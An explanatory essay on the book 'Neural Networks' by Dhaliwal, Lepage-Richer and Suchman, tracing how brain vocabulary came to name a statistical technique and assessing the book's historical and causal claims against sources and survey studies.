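# Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal on the brain metaphor and the naming of "neural" networks

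## What is "neural" about a neural network, and who is questioning the name?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that finds patterns in data using many simple units joined by adjustable numbers. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers all run on such networks. Much of their vocabulary comes from the study of the brain. Engineers often call the units "neurons", the adjusting of the numbers "learning", and the whole a "neural network". In *Neural Networks*, Dhaliwal, Lepage-Richer and Suchman (2024) ask how a statistical technique came to be described in this language and why the language has lasted.

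### One unit and one step of training

A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is the number that sets how strongly one unit's output counts in another's sum. Suppose a unit has the inputs 1, 0 and 1 and the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.8. Its sum is

1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0.8 = 1.3

Under a common rule, the unit then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Here the unit outputs 1.3. If the second input had been 2, the sum would have been −0.7 and the output 0. A large network has many such units arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

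Training adjusts the weights step by step to bring the outputs closer to a chosen target. If the target for these three inputs is 1.0, the output is 0.3 too high. The error is usually defined as half the square of the difference, which here is ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. (The half is there only to cancel a 2 that appears in the calculus.) The slope of the error with respect to each weight is the difference times the input on that weight, so it is 0.3 for the first weight, 0 for the second and 0.3 for the third. The training program multiplies each slope by a small fraction, called the step size, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the first and third weights fall by 0.03, to 0.47 and 0.77. The second weight stays at −1 because its input was 0. The new sum is 1.24, and the error falls to about 0.029. Training repeats this over many examples. In a network with several layers,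 the program calculates the slopes from the output backwards, a procedure called backpropagation.

This arithmetic can be described without mentioning neurons. The inputs and the weights are two lists of numbers, and multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives what mathematicians call a dot product. For a whole layer, the lists of weights form the rows of a table, or matrix. A second unit with the weights −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 would add a second row, and multiplying the table by the input list would give 1.3 and −0.3, which the cut at zero turns into 1.3 and 0. Software does the calculation in much this way. A statistician would recognize the training step as a routine method for fitting a line to data.

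Dhaliwal and colleagues build on this freedom of description. They write that any given network could just as well appear as a series of matrices multiplying one another, as a set diagram, or as a tree with weighted branches. The point holds if the matrix version includes the cut at zero between the layers, since without it the chain of products collapses into a single matrix. Their definition of the units as "probabilistically weighted" could mislead, because weights in an ordinary network are plain numbers, and the −1 in the example could not be a probability.

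Dhaliwal and his co-authors cite a figure by Frank Rosenblatt, the Cornell researcher who devised an early trainable network called the perceptron. The figure, from *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), shows the same system in three ways. A network diagram shows each unit and connection, a set diagram groups the sensory units together and draws the middle units as overlapping regions, and a third diagram is little more than a row of letters with arrows between them. Dhaliwal and his co-authors take the figure as a sign that, up to the 1960s, researchers had no agreed way to represent a neural network. Rosenblatt's text supports a milder claim, since he treated the three as views of one system and chose among them by how much detail he needed. (Their book's caption also calls the system single-layer, where Rosenblatt calls it three-layer.) Still, the familiar picture of circles and lines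 was optional, even for him. A description without neurons was available almost from the start, since *Principles of Neurodynamics* also defines an "interaction matrix", a table of the weights between all pairs of units, and a correction rule that leaves the weights alone after a right answer and otherwise shifts them according to the sign of the error.

### Where the words came from

The biological side of the story begins with a dispute over what the brain consists of. In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi published a staining method in which thin slices of brain are soaked in potassium dichromate and then in silver nitrate, until the tissue blackens and its fine structure is visible under the microscope. Golgi saw a continuous web, a "diffuse nervous network". The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and argued in 1888, from work on birds, that the brain consists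 of separate cells that connect without merging. Cajal's view was the most widely accepted by the end of the century, according to *The dendritic spine story*, a history of the research.

Dhaliwal and colleagues see little reason to think that Ramón y Cajal's images were more accurate than Golgi's, and they note that the first conclusive pictures of the gaps between cells came only in 1955. They credit Ramón y Cajal's success to his standing as a professional scientist, his demonstrations abroad and the international network he built, among other things. His view was indeed accepted before it was proven, but that does not make the choice arbitrary, since the later pictures showed that he had been right about the gaps.

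The book's introduction says that Ramón y Cajal formally introduced the neuron in 1888. That is fair for the idea, but the word "neuron" was proposed in 1891 by the Berlin anatomist Heinrich Waldeyer, as a name for the nerve unit (Mehta, Mehta and colleagues, 2019, *Etymology and the neuron(e)*). The Greek word could mean a sinew, a tendon or a cord. Two English-speaking authors had already revived it in the 1880s, one for part of the compound eye of insects and their relatives, the other for the brain and spinal cord as a whole. Ramón y Cajal reportedly grumbled that Waldeyer had only summarised his research in a newspaper and invented a term. The book points out the irony that "neural network" joins an adjective now tied to Ramón y Cajal's separate cells to a noun from Golgi's losing theory.

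Lepage-Richer, in his own chapter, goes further and dates the neural network itself to Ramón y Cajal, quoting his 1907 French phrase "réseau du soma neuronal". The phrase is weak evidence for so early a date, because it literally means "network of the neuronal cell body", which sounds more like a structure inside one cell than a network of many cells.

The name's path into computing began in the 1940s. In 1943, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published a paper that treated neurons as either on or off and showed how "nets" of them could carry out logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not". Pitts had written of "neuron networks" the year before. According to an article in The Conversation, the model failed as a picture of real neurons and McCulloch and Pitts later gave it up, but the name survived because early computer scientists found the model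 useful for designing logic circuits and kept its terms. The name also took a more direct route through Rosenblatt (1958), who cited McCulloch and Pitts and wrote of an "imperfect neural network" with many random connections. He complained that symbolic logic was poorly suited to studying such a network, so he looked for different mathematics but kept the name.

For Rosenblatt, the name was close to literal. He wrote in 1961 that a perceptron is "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". He adopted the term "neurodynamics" only after much hesitation, to show how his work related to established disciplines. He had meant "perceptron" as a general name for a variety of nerve nets, and he regretted that it made people think of one particular machine.

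At Stanford, around the same time, the engineer Bernard Widrow trained a shoebox-sized device called ADALINE, short for "adaptive linear neuron", according to Stanford Magazine's *Trailblazer of computers that learn*. His training rule, least mean squares (LMS), is essentially the step worked through above. The same component goes by different names depending on the field and the use, although its core arithmetic stays the same. Widrow and Winter call it an adaptive linear combiner, and explain that it becomes part of an adaptive filter when engineers wire it up for signal processing, and an "adaptive neuron" when they connect its output to a device that rounds the result to fixed levels. High-speed modems came to rely on such filters.

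By the end of the 1960s most researchers had left neural networks for symbolic AI, which builds AI from explicit symbols and rules. The rival approach, connectionist AI, uses networks of units whose behaviour is learned from data. To recognise a handwritten 7, a symbolic programmer would write rules about strokes and angles, while a connectionist would train a network on thousands of labelled sevens. Dhaliwal similarly describes symbolists as relying on increasingly complex but largely predetermined rules, and connectionists as holding that the system must discover its own way of working. In the usual telling, a 1969 critique by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert completed the move away from neural networks, and faster hardware and backpropagation brought them back in the 1980s. Dhaliwal and his co-authors distrust this story because its tellers blame every setback on a shortage of computing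 power, as if the networks had only needed better machines to succeed.

The titles of well-known works show that other names were in use at every stage, so the survival of "neural" needs explaining. Leaders of the 1980s revival, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, called their manifesto *Parallel Distributed Processing*, and Hinton's 1990 survey uses the term "connectionist" learning, although a journal named *Neural Networks* already existed by then. The best-known textbook and the best-known review article of the next boom, from 2016 and 2015, are both called "Deep Learning". These titles are suggestive but poor evidence of motive, and they do not establish that researchers dropped the word "neural" in bad times or took it up again in good ones.

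### The authors and their question

Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal has a first degree in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology in Indore and a doctorate in English and science and technology studies from the University of California, Davis, according to the University of Basel's profile, *Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal*. The University of Basel appointed him professor of digital humanities, with a focus on AI, from 1 September 2024. Théo Lepage-Richer was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Toronto when the book came out and has written on AI in government. Lucy Suchman is professor emerita of the anthropology of science and technology at Lancaster University and was a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center for twenty years.

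The three wrote the introduction together and one chapter each. Lepage-Richer's "Neural Media" is a history in three episodes: Ramón y Cajal's anatomy, McCulloch's psychiatry and the Canadian public funding behind Hinton's work. Dhaliwal's "On Parascientific Mediations" is about the media around research proper in which scientists think and persuade, from Ramón y Cajal's science fiction to online courses. Suchman's "The Neural Network at Its Limits" compares Hinton with the neuroscientist Gillian Einstein and looks at where the likeness between brain and computer breaks down for each of them.

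Their joint thesis is mainly about how the picture of neurons as weighted units "became, and remained, fundamental" to ideas of intelligence in people and machines alike. They also doubt that neurons can be modelled this way, but they mention this only in passing ("though we do, of course, question that"). They argue that nothing about the technique made the picture inevitable. Establishing it took "sustained efforts to naturalize a specific understanding of intelligence", that is, to make a particular human idea look like a fact of nature by reading it into the brain.

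For this reason they hold that the matter goes beyond "mere analogies and metaphors". An ordinary analogy uses something familiar to explain something strange, but they describe something more like a loop. Engineers borrow the neuron to describe a program that extracts patterns from data; people then come to see extracting patterns as what brains do; and that view of the brain makes the program look like a mind in the making. If they are right, an engineer who protests that "neural" is only a figure of speech has not answered them, because their complaint is about what people now believe about brains as well as software. Their argument also needs separate evidence that the language did change what people believe. Rosenblatt partly fits the loop, since he hoped to learn about brains from his networks, but he also wrote that he was fully aware of how much he had simplified.

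The authors call their attitude ambivalence. They take the term from the media theorist Patrick Jagoda, for whom it means staying close to an object without embracing or dismissing it, and they add that it doesn't mean lacking a political position. They do lean toward opposition, and announce in the same introduction that they want to interrupt the "hegemonic project" that neural networks have come to stand for. Yet they propose no new name. By the logic of their own argument, a new name would not do much, since the neural vocabulary flourished even though Widrow's colleagues had the term "adaptive linear combiner" available.

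Critics also question the idea that neural networks are universal. In 1989 Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that layered networks can approximate a very wide class of functions (rules that assign outputs to inputs) as closely as one likes, given enough units and the right weights. The theorem shows that such weights exist, but it does not provide them, guarantee that training will find them or put a practical limit on the number of units needed. Nor does it imply that the network works in the same way as the thing it imitates. Polynomials can approximate any continuous curve over a bounded stretch, but fitting one to weather or stock market data does not show that the weather or the market works like a polynomial.

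Dhaliwal and colleagues argue that since this proof people have treated neural networks as a universal machine, able to capture the essentials of any system, and have paid little attention to what happens to a system once someone redescribes it as a network of simple units. They see the networks as malleable rather than universal, and think they turn up everywhere because people can bend the scheme to fit almost anything. This is a sound caution against reading too much into the theorem, but it is shakier as history, because the introduction cites nobody who drew the larger conclusion from the proof. Its examples of writers who recast governments, corporations and societies as neural-like networks are Karl Deutsch in 1966, Stafford Beer in 1972 and Niklas Luhmann, whose book first appeared in German in 1984. All three wrote before 1989, so the wide appeal of the picture must have had other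 sources.

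## How does Dhaliwal explain the public success of the neural picture?

In his own chapter, Dhaliwal argues that the neural picture owes part of its public success to what scientists write and teach outside research papers, such as short stories, advice books and online courses. He calls this material parascientific media. In his account, it helped the public accept two positions that had already prevailed among specialists: that separate neurons do the brain's thinking, and that artificial intelligence means artificial neural networks.

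### A term from a quarrel about nanotechnology

Kaplan and Radin (2011) coined the term in *Bounding an emerging technology*, a study of a debate about molecule-sized machines. In 2003 the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News printed an exchange between K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had popularised the idea of such machines, and the chemist Richard Smalley, who held that they could not work. Kaplan and Radin apply the term to publications that have close ties to the scientific journals but also address other kinds of experts. They argue that the people behind these publications drew both men into the debate and reduced a complex set of uncertainties to two opposed views, which affected policy and research agendas.

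Dhaliwal uses the term more broadly, to cover fiction, advice books, courses, slide shows, online forums, grant applications, pitches to investors and the forms that academics fill in for their universities. Kaplan and Radin studied media that stepped in during a controversy, but he is mostly interested in the period afterwards, when the winners still have to make their view seem ordinary. His largest change is the claim that scientists also use these media to think, and that a story can help them do so even if it never mentions the science at issue.

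This breadth makes the term harder to test. A historian can check Kaplan and Radin's claim by looking at what the editors did and what positions people held before the editors stepped in. But if a university form can be parascientific, so can almost anything a scientist writes apart from the research paper. The value of the wider term therefore depends on the two cases Dhaliwal offers.

### Cajal as "Doctor Bacteria"

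Ramón y Cajal wrote a set of science fiction stories in 1885 and 1886 and passed them around privately. He published some of them only in 1905, under the pseudonym Doctor Bacteria, a year before he shared the Nobel Prize with Golgi.

Juan Fernández, the hero of "The Corrected Pessimist", is a scientist who has failed to win a university chair and is losing hope of marrying the woman he loves. A "spirit of science" appears to him, and they argue about why the world permits so much pain and whether bacteria do any good. Juan asks for eyes that magnify like a microscope, and the spirit reluctantly grants them for a year. Juan soon suffers from the gift, because he sees unpleasant detail in paintings, in the air he breathes and in his beloved's face. When he finally uses his new sight for research, he finds the germs of smallpox, measles and syphilis, but nobody believes him.

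Dhaliwal treats Juan as a stand-in for Cajal, who had also lost competitions for university chairs and whose science also depended on getting others to see what he saw through a lens. He reads the story as a "playground" for thought, where the dialogue let Cajal argue both sides of a question and the ending let him explore how little an observation counts until other scientists accept it. Because Cajal held the stories back for almost twenty years, Dhaliwal does not think he wrote them to recruit supporters. He does think that publishing them as the neuron theory was gaining acceptance helped consolidate it. He sees Cajal's *Advice for a Young Investigator* (1897) similarly, and reports that people were still giving it as a present at a neuroscience graduation he attended.

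The dates are a problem for this account. Dhaliwal writes that the debate about the nerve net was "still raging" when Cajal wrote the stories. Anatomists had been discussing such a net since the early 1870s, but Cajal had not yet joined the debate. He first saw Golgi's stain in 1887 and published his paper on separate cells in 1888. When he wrote the stories in 1885 and 1886, he had neither the method nor the theory, so he cannot have used the stories to work through his dispute with Golgi. He might have rewritten them before 1905, but Dhaliwal does not suggest this.

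Several details in Dhaliwal's chapter, along with the pseudonym, suggest that Cajal was preoccupied with a different science, bacteriology, when he wrote the stories. He spent part of the mid-1880s fighting cholera, and in 1885 the provincial government of Zaragoza rewarded him with a modern Zeiss microscope. In another story, a bacteriologist who suspects his wife of an affair infects her supposed lover with bovine tuberculosis, waits to see whether she falls ill too, and writes up the results for a journal. In a third, a scientist uses bacteriology to explain a haunted house. Juan's great medical discoveries are also germs.

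A more modest claim is still defensible: Cajal was already thinking about a scientist who sees what others cannot before he had a theory of the neuron to defend, and this may have prepared him for the later quarrel. But this does little to explain why the public came to believe in neurons. Most anatomists had accepted his view by 1905, and Dhaliwal doesn't say how many people read the stories or what they thought of them.

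### Andrew Ng and the online course

The other case takes place more than a century later. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, started working for Google in 2011 and co-founded Google Brain, a research team whose name reflects its debt to biology. His Stanford course on machine learning went online that October. In 2012 he and his colleague Daphne Koller launched Coursera, a company that offers university courses online, and its popular courses eventually drew more than 100,000 students each.

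Dhaliwal describes Ng as the first prominent connectionist to press for running neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for drawing images on screens. This idea was controversial around 2008. Ng also had an unusually large audience, since his Stanford classes were full and *Forbes*, *The New York Times* and *Wired* all profiled him. Dhaliwal observes that these profiles did not clearly distinguish his teaching, research and work for Google. The *Forbes* profile presented Marvin Minsky, a longtime critic of neural networks, as the antagonist.

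Dhaliwal argues that Coursera helped Ng and his peers narrow the question of what artificial intelligence might be to one about neural networks on GPUs. In his account, students who logged in to learn about AI first met an apparently stable subject called machine learning, then learned to equate it with AI, and after that with neural networks. As evidence he cites "a quick glance at Coursera's webpages over time", but he quotes none of those pages.

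The content of the 2011 course does not fit this description well. Only two of its eighteen lecture units dealt with neural networks. The rest covered topics such as linear regression, clustering and recommender systems, so a student who finished the course would have seen neural networks as one method among many. Coursera was unlikely to promote neural networks alone, because its co-founder Koller worked on probabilistic graphical models. These models are also drawn as circles and lines, but the circles stand for uncertain quantities, such as a disease and its symptoms, and the lines show which quantities directly affect the probabilities of others. Koller taught a Coursera course on them in 2012.

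Dhaliwal's description fits Coursera's later catalogue better, because in 2017 Ng launched a series of courses there entirely on deep learning. By then, neural networks were already the leading method in AI. This timing is consistent with Dhaliwal's view that parascientific media consolidate a victory, but it means the courses cannot explain how neural networks won.

Dhaliwal also wrongly presents the AI of around 2010 as a choice between neural networks and symbolic AI. In the fields where neural networks first broke through, their main rivals were other statistical methods that also learned from data. For recognising images, researchers often used support vector machines, which separate two kinds of example by the widest possible margin. For speech, they used hidden Markov models, which work out the likeliest sequence of sounds behind a recording. Neural networks then beat these methods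 in open competition. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, where each program could suggest five labels for a photograph, the winning neural network missed the right label about 15% of the time, against about 26% for the best rival team. Specialists therefore had a good reason to switch that had little to do with the word "neural", and journalists had a real success to report. Dhaliwal reduces a field of many competing methods to two camps, which is what Kaplan and Radin accuse the nanotechnology press of doing.

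### From the course to the "neural subject"

Dhaliwal also tries to explain how a medium could help a scientist think. The scientist must first fit the idea to the form. Slides require short points in a fixed order, and soft science fiction has no room for a chemical formula. Working within these limits can then lead the scientist to new thoughts about the idea. For example, a lecturer writing quiz questions for an online course must decide what students can take as given and what they have to infer, and may come to see the method in a new way.

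This is plausible to anyone who has taught, but Dhaliwal doesn't name any of Ng's ideas that changed this way. Geoffrey Hinton provides a better example. In a lecture for his 2012 Coursera course on neural networks, he presented RMSprop, a training method he developed with his student Tijmen Tieleman. They never published it as a paper, so researchers who use it cite the lecture slides.

In basic training, the program multiplies every slope by the same step size, so a weight with a slope of 0.3 moves a hundred times as far as one with a slope of 0.003. RMSprop first divides each weight's slope by the square root of a running average of its recent squared slopes. If both slopes have been steady for a while, the division gives about 1 for each (0.3 ÷ 0.3 and 0.003 ÷ 0.003), and the two weights move equally far. The method became a standard tool. Here an online course was part of research itself,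 as one would expect from Dhaliwal's theory. But the example shows only that Hinton first made the method public in a lecture, and he may have had it before he planned the course.

Dhaliwal, following earlier scholars, calls the people this process produces neural subjects, meaning people who understand their own thinking, and so themselves, in terms of neurons. He holds that because they believe neurons and their connections produce intelligence, they take artificial neural networks as the model of machine intelligence. They also see the networks as a challenge to their own standing as thinking beings. The prospect of a job in Silicon Valley gives students a further reason to accept the picture. Once enough people accept it, he argues, they may never consider other approaches to AI, because the question of how to build it seems settled.

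Dhaliwal's step from brains to machines is weaker than he makes it sound. He writes that "it follows", but someone can believe that neurons do all our thinking and that a "neural" network bears very little resemblance to them. Whether people actually make this step is an empirical question.

Dhaliwal says he does not want to draw "direct causal lines" between a side's use of parascientific media and its victory. Yet he also calls these media "crucial cogs in the machines" that form neural subjects, which implies that they have some effect. His disclaimer applies only to the contest among specialists, and he still makes two other claims. The first is that scientists develop their ideas in such media, which historians could test with drafts, letters and lecture notes. The second is that the media help change how the public understands brains and machines. This is a causal claim about beliefs,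 but he does not support it with surveys, interviews with students or a comparison with people who never took the courses.

### Do the words change what people think of AI?

Many critics of AI language take such an effect for granted. *AI as a flying blue brain?* (2022), a commentary from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, lists "neural" with "learning" and "vision" among the words that attribute human traits to machines. It warns that the brain metaphor spreads the idea that a machine works like a human brain, but presents no data on whether readers draw that conclusion.

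The largest recent body of data comes from a survey in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, *From tools to thieves*) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." in their own words. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and used software to help sort most of them into twenty groups. About 10% of the answers (1,187) compared AI to a brain. About the same share compared it to tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives, and 9% compared it to search engines.

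One answer in ten is a lot for an open question and shows that the brain comes readily to mind, but it is far too small a share to show that the public thinks of AI mainly in neural terms. The brain's share did not change significantly over the period, while comparisons with social roles such as teacher, friend and assistant became more common and comparisons with computers declined. Respondents who compared AI to a brain mostly had in mind something that reasons or solves problems, rather than neurons.

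Cheng and colleagues also asked how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date of the survey together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to use AI. The twenty metaphors accounted for another 3% and 2%. People who chose the brain tended to trust AI more, even after the researchers allowed for how warm, competent and human-like each answer made AI sound. The metaphor may have raised their trust, or people who already trusted AI may have chosen a flattering comparison. Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot show which is the cause.

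An experiment can settle this because the researcher decides who reads which word. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot", "machine learning" or "sophisticated statistical model", and asked what they associated with it. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, as one would expect when the terms range from "computer" to "decision support system". It also accounted for 14% of the variation in how human-like the thing seemed, and people rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms. The term made no significant difference when the same people judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

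In a further experiment with 622 people, Langer and colleagues described a system that made decisions about workers, and again varied only its name. "Sophisticated statistical model" received the highest ratings for trust and fairness when the system evaluated employees' performance, but the lowest when it assigned maintenance jobs. That phrase is close to how a statistician might describe a neural network, but such plain language does not reliably make people more cautious. None of the ten terms tested contained the word "neural".

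The closest test of that word is in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), by Inie, Druga and colleagues. They invented pairs of AI products and described each product in both human-like and plain language. Each of their 954 participants saw one product of a pair in human-like language and the other in plain language, and chose which to trust. For some products the human-like language was biological. In the human-like version, a legal program for juries ran on "neural networks" and had a "brain" with "digital neurons", while in the plain version it ran on "weighted networks" and had a CPU (a computer's main processor) with "algorithms".

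The biological wording made no detectable difference. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the one with that wording in 601 of 1,243 cases, or 48.4% (p = 0.24, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time). When asked which product would give its users better results, they chose it 49.2% of the time (p = 0.55). Treating the choices as independent gives the first figure a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points, so a large advantage for the biological wording is unlikely, at least for short descriptions of made-up products.

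Verbs of thought such as "understands" and "remembers" did slightly better, with 53% of choices in the question about personal use. But the whole advantage came from the first of two rounds. It vanished in the second, when Inie and colleagues moved these verbs to different products, which suggests that the kind of product mattered more than the verbs.

None of these studies isolates the word "neural". Inie and colleagues changed four or five expressions at a time, so "neural networks" could have attracted some readers while "digital neurons" put others off. They also measured trust, and a person can distrust a machine while believing that it works like a brain. Dhaliwal's neural subjects are people with a certain view of their own minds, and none of the three teams asked participants about that view. Some participants did notice the word, though not always in the way critics fear. One preferred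 a legal program because it "doesn't use neural networks", although the researchers had only renamed them.

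## What do the authors say the words "neuron", "learning" and "intelligence" hide?

In their chapters of *Neural Networks*, Suchman and Lepage-Richer argue that AI language turns attention away from people. These include the programmers who set a network's goals, the workers who prepare its examples, and the patients and colonial subjects on whom earlier scientists tried out their theories of the nervous system.

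### Hinton's "neurons"

Suchman builds her case on a 2019 *Wired* interview in which the magazine's editor, Nicholas Thompson, asked Geoffrey Hinton to explain neural networks. Hinton first called the processing elements "very loosely models of neurons", but he soon dropped the qualification. He then said that a "neuron" multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up and "decides whether to send an output", describing the cut at zero as a decision.

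In the same conversation Hinton made a very strong claim about brains and a very weak one. "We are neural nets," he told Thompson. "Anything we can do they can do." But when Thompson pressed him about a technique with no known counterpart in the brain, he replied that he was not doing computational neuroscience and that his work was "neuro-inspired, not a neural model". Suchman thinks the double meaning of "neuron" lets him move between these positions without seeming to change his mind. She accepts that one thing can be both a model and an inspiration, but objects that Hinton can avoid accountability by making the strong claim and retreating to the weak one when challenged.

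The two statements are easier to reconcile than she suggests. A doctor can say that hearts are pumps and also that a bicycle pump is no model of a heart. But a bicycle pump cannot do a heart's job, so sharing a name with the brain is no evidence for Hinton's claim that "anything we can do they can do". That claim needs evidence from what artificial networks achieve.

Hinton has since gone further, telling Andrew Marr on LBC in January 2025 that he thought AI was already conscious. He asked Marr to imagine replacing one brain cell with a tiny device that behaves exactly like it. The person would presumably still be conscious, and Hinton suggested that the same would hold as more cells were replaced. This is a serious argument about perfect substitutes for brain cells. The units in today's networks are not such substitutes, as Hinton himself had told Thompson, so he needs a further argument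 to show that existing AI is conscious. Suchman wrote before this interview, but it fits her account of how he uses the word.

Suchman also notices that the grammatical subject changes in Hinton's explanation. At first the neuron does the adding and deciding, but then he says that all "you" have to do is wire up a huge number of these elements and "just figure out how to change the weights". For Suchman, this "you" reveals human involvement that the rest of the description hides. She is right that people are involved. They choose the examples, the measure of error and the rule for changing the weights, but the training program automatically changes the weights themselves, and a large network has billions of them. Suchman is more exact in a note, where she writes that the programmer defines the system's "objective functions", the formulas that score its outputs.

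### "Learning" and the right answer

Suchman's criticism of the word "learning" also centres on the measure of error. In a neural network, she writes, learning means optimising the calculation to produce a "correct" output, and people with relevant knowledge have decided what counts as correct. Suppose a hospital trains a network to find tumours in scans that its radiologists have already labelled. Training brings the network's answers closer to theirs. If the radiologists regularly miss a certain kind of tumour, a network that also misses it will score better than one that finds it.

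Suchman traces the ambition behind the word "learning" to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The proposal conjectured that people could describe "every aspect of learning" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. In the *Wired* interview Hinton moves from this kind of learning to learning in schools. He says that once researchers understand how the brain learns, they should be able to improve education, and that conversational assistants will one day teach children. Suchman objects that he treats learning as happening inside the brain, while the surroundings merely supply suitable input. His hope is reasonable if brains and programs learn in similar ways, but calling both processes "learning" doesn't show that they do.

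One of her examples comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning. Researchers had trained a network to play Breakout, a video game in which the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The network became famous for having "realized" that the best technique was to dig a tunnel through the wall, so the ball could bounce around behind it. Marcus replied that the network had no concept of a tunnel, a wall or a game. It received the pixels on the screen, and training adjusted it to raise the score.

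Breakout also shows where Suchman's definition is too narrow. People had decided that points were good, but training produced the tunnel strategy without anyone marking it as the right answer. The definition also fits chatbots imperfectly. In much of their training, a network predicts the next word of an existing text, and the correct answer is the word the writer used, so nobody has to label anything. Suchman recognises in a note that training without labels relies less on human labour, but adds that people still judge whether the results are meaningful. Human standards therefore enter through the choice of goal, the choice of texts and the final assessment, even when people do not specify each answer.

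### Three uses of "intelligence"

The word "intelligence" is even more flexible. Dhaliwal, citing his own essay *What Do We Critique When We Critique Technology?* (2023), writes that "everything and nothing can be socially coded as an intelligence problem". AI researchers have worked on problems including chess, other games and language, and whoever chooses the test influences who or what looks intelligent.

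Lepage-Richer supports this suspicion with three historical episodes. In each, he argues, a scientist used a picture of the nervous system to rank, treat or organise people, while discounting what those people themselves knew. He classes neural networks, along with "smart" devices and neurohacking, as "neural media", his term for media that present a technological view of human biology, psychology and social life as natural.

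The first episode concerns race. Ramón y Cajal served as a medical officer in Cuba during its first war of independence, and in his memoirs he ranked the island's inhabitants. He put what he called "the native race" and people of African descent at the bottom, followed by Creoles, then Cubans of recent European ancestry, with Spaniards from Spain at the top. In 1894 he gave such rankings a basis in the brain. He argued that a large brain did not guarantee intelligence because the connections between neurons mattered more than their number, and he attributed "inferior intelligence" in some human groups with larger brains to imperfect connections.

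This is good evidence that Ramón y Cajal used the neuron to justify racism, but weaker evidence that racism led him to the neuron, because the texts Lepage-Richer quotes on the point all date from after the 1888 paper on separate cells. The evidence linking the neuron to colonial policy is weaker still. In 1910 Ramón y Cajal proposed medical brigades for Spain's territories in the Gulf of Guinea, which he described as a paradise for germs. Lepage-Richer reports that almost all the studies in that document dealt with the parasite behind sleeping sickness, and none looked for differences between European and African neurons. Bacteriology could have led to the same policy even if Golgi had been right about the brain.

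The second episode is about psychiatry. Computer scientists remember the 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts for its logic, but the two men also hoped to explain mental illness in physical terms, without relying on patients' own accounts. In 1944 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation agreed to fund a trial of electroshock therapy under McCulloch at the Illinois Neuropsychiatric Institute. Twenty-five patients diagnosed with schizophrenia were to receive shocks three times a week over several years. McCulloch looked in their blood and urine for chemical traces of electrical changes in the brain, which he did not measure directly.

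After a year, some patients had improved and others had not, so McCulloch concluded that schizophrenia was two diseases. He thought the patients who improved had a faulty neural system and the others had a faulty metabolism that called for insulin or carbon dioxide. Later research disproved the distinction. His reasoning was also close to circular, since he sorted patients into diseases by whether his treatment had worked. About half of American psychiatric institutions were using electroshock by the early 1940s, and McCulloch's model gave this existing practice a theory it had lacked.

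Lepage-Richer's third episode concerns Canadian research funding. In 1982 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) set up a programme in AI. It had little money and a very large country to cover, so it let researchers stay at their own universities, freed them from their usual duties and required them to work together. Hinton joined later in the decade. In 1985 a royal commission suggested that AI could take over mental work and free Canadians from laborious office jobs for more creative ones. In a 1987 report, the government went further and hoped for "substitutes for [human] expertise" in public administration.

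With public grants, Hinton then worked on programs that recognised speech sounds, read handwritten digits on envelopes and turned hand gestures into signals for a computer. Lepage-Richer argues that such programs reduce workers to polishing or carrying out a computer's output, so the workers become easier to manage and replace. He shows convincingly that officials wanted this. But he names no post office or ministry where it happened, and the gesture program could just as well have given a voice to people who cannot speak.

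Lepage-Richer also relies on a likeness between CIFAR, which coordinated scattered researchers, and Hinton's networks, which coordinated simple units. In both cases, he writes, the challenge was to organise limited resources. This resemblance does not prove influence, and Lepage-Richer himself attributes CIFAR's structure to its small budget and Canada's size. Hinton had also developed backpropagation with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams in the United States before he moved to Toronto. Canadian funding may well have affected which applications he pursued, but it cannot have shaped backpropagation, which already existed.

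A bad origin also doesn't make a model inaccurate. Neurons are separate cells regardless of what Ramón y Cajal thought of Cubans. Lepage-Richer's reply is that his history "goes beyond the question" of whether simulated units represent neurons accurately. He and his co-authors mainly ask how the neural picture became so important and whom it served, and the motives of scientists and their sponsors are relevant evidence for that. But he also raises accuracy in the same passage, where he speaks of the "repeated failure" of attempts to reduce complex phenomena to structures that scientists can locate and manipulate. The episodes he recounts only partly support this. McCulloch's two diseases did not exist, but Ramón y Cajal's cells do, and networks did learn to read digits.

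### The people behind the examples

Lepage-Richer's most direct evidence of hidden work comes from two publications with only passing remarks about the people who organised the data. In one, Hinton and two colleagues trained a speech program on 768 sound samples. In the other, from 2009, Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky described a collection of 60,000 images. The best-known version of this collection, CIFAR-10, is named after the institute that helped to pay for it. The people who labelled the images supplied the "correct" outputs towards which later networks "learned", so the usual description of training omits their work if it mentions only the program.

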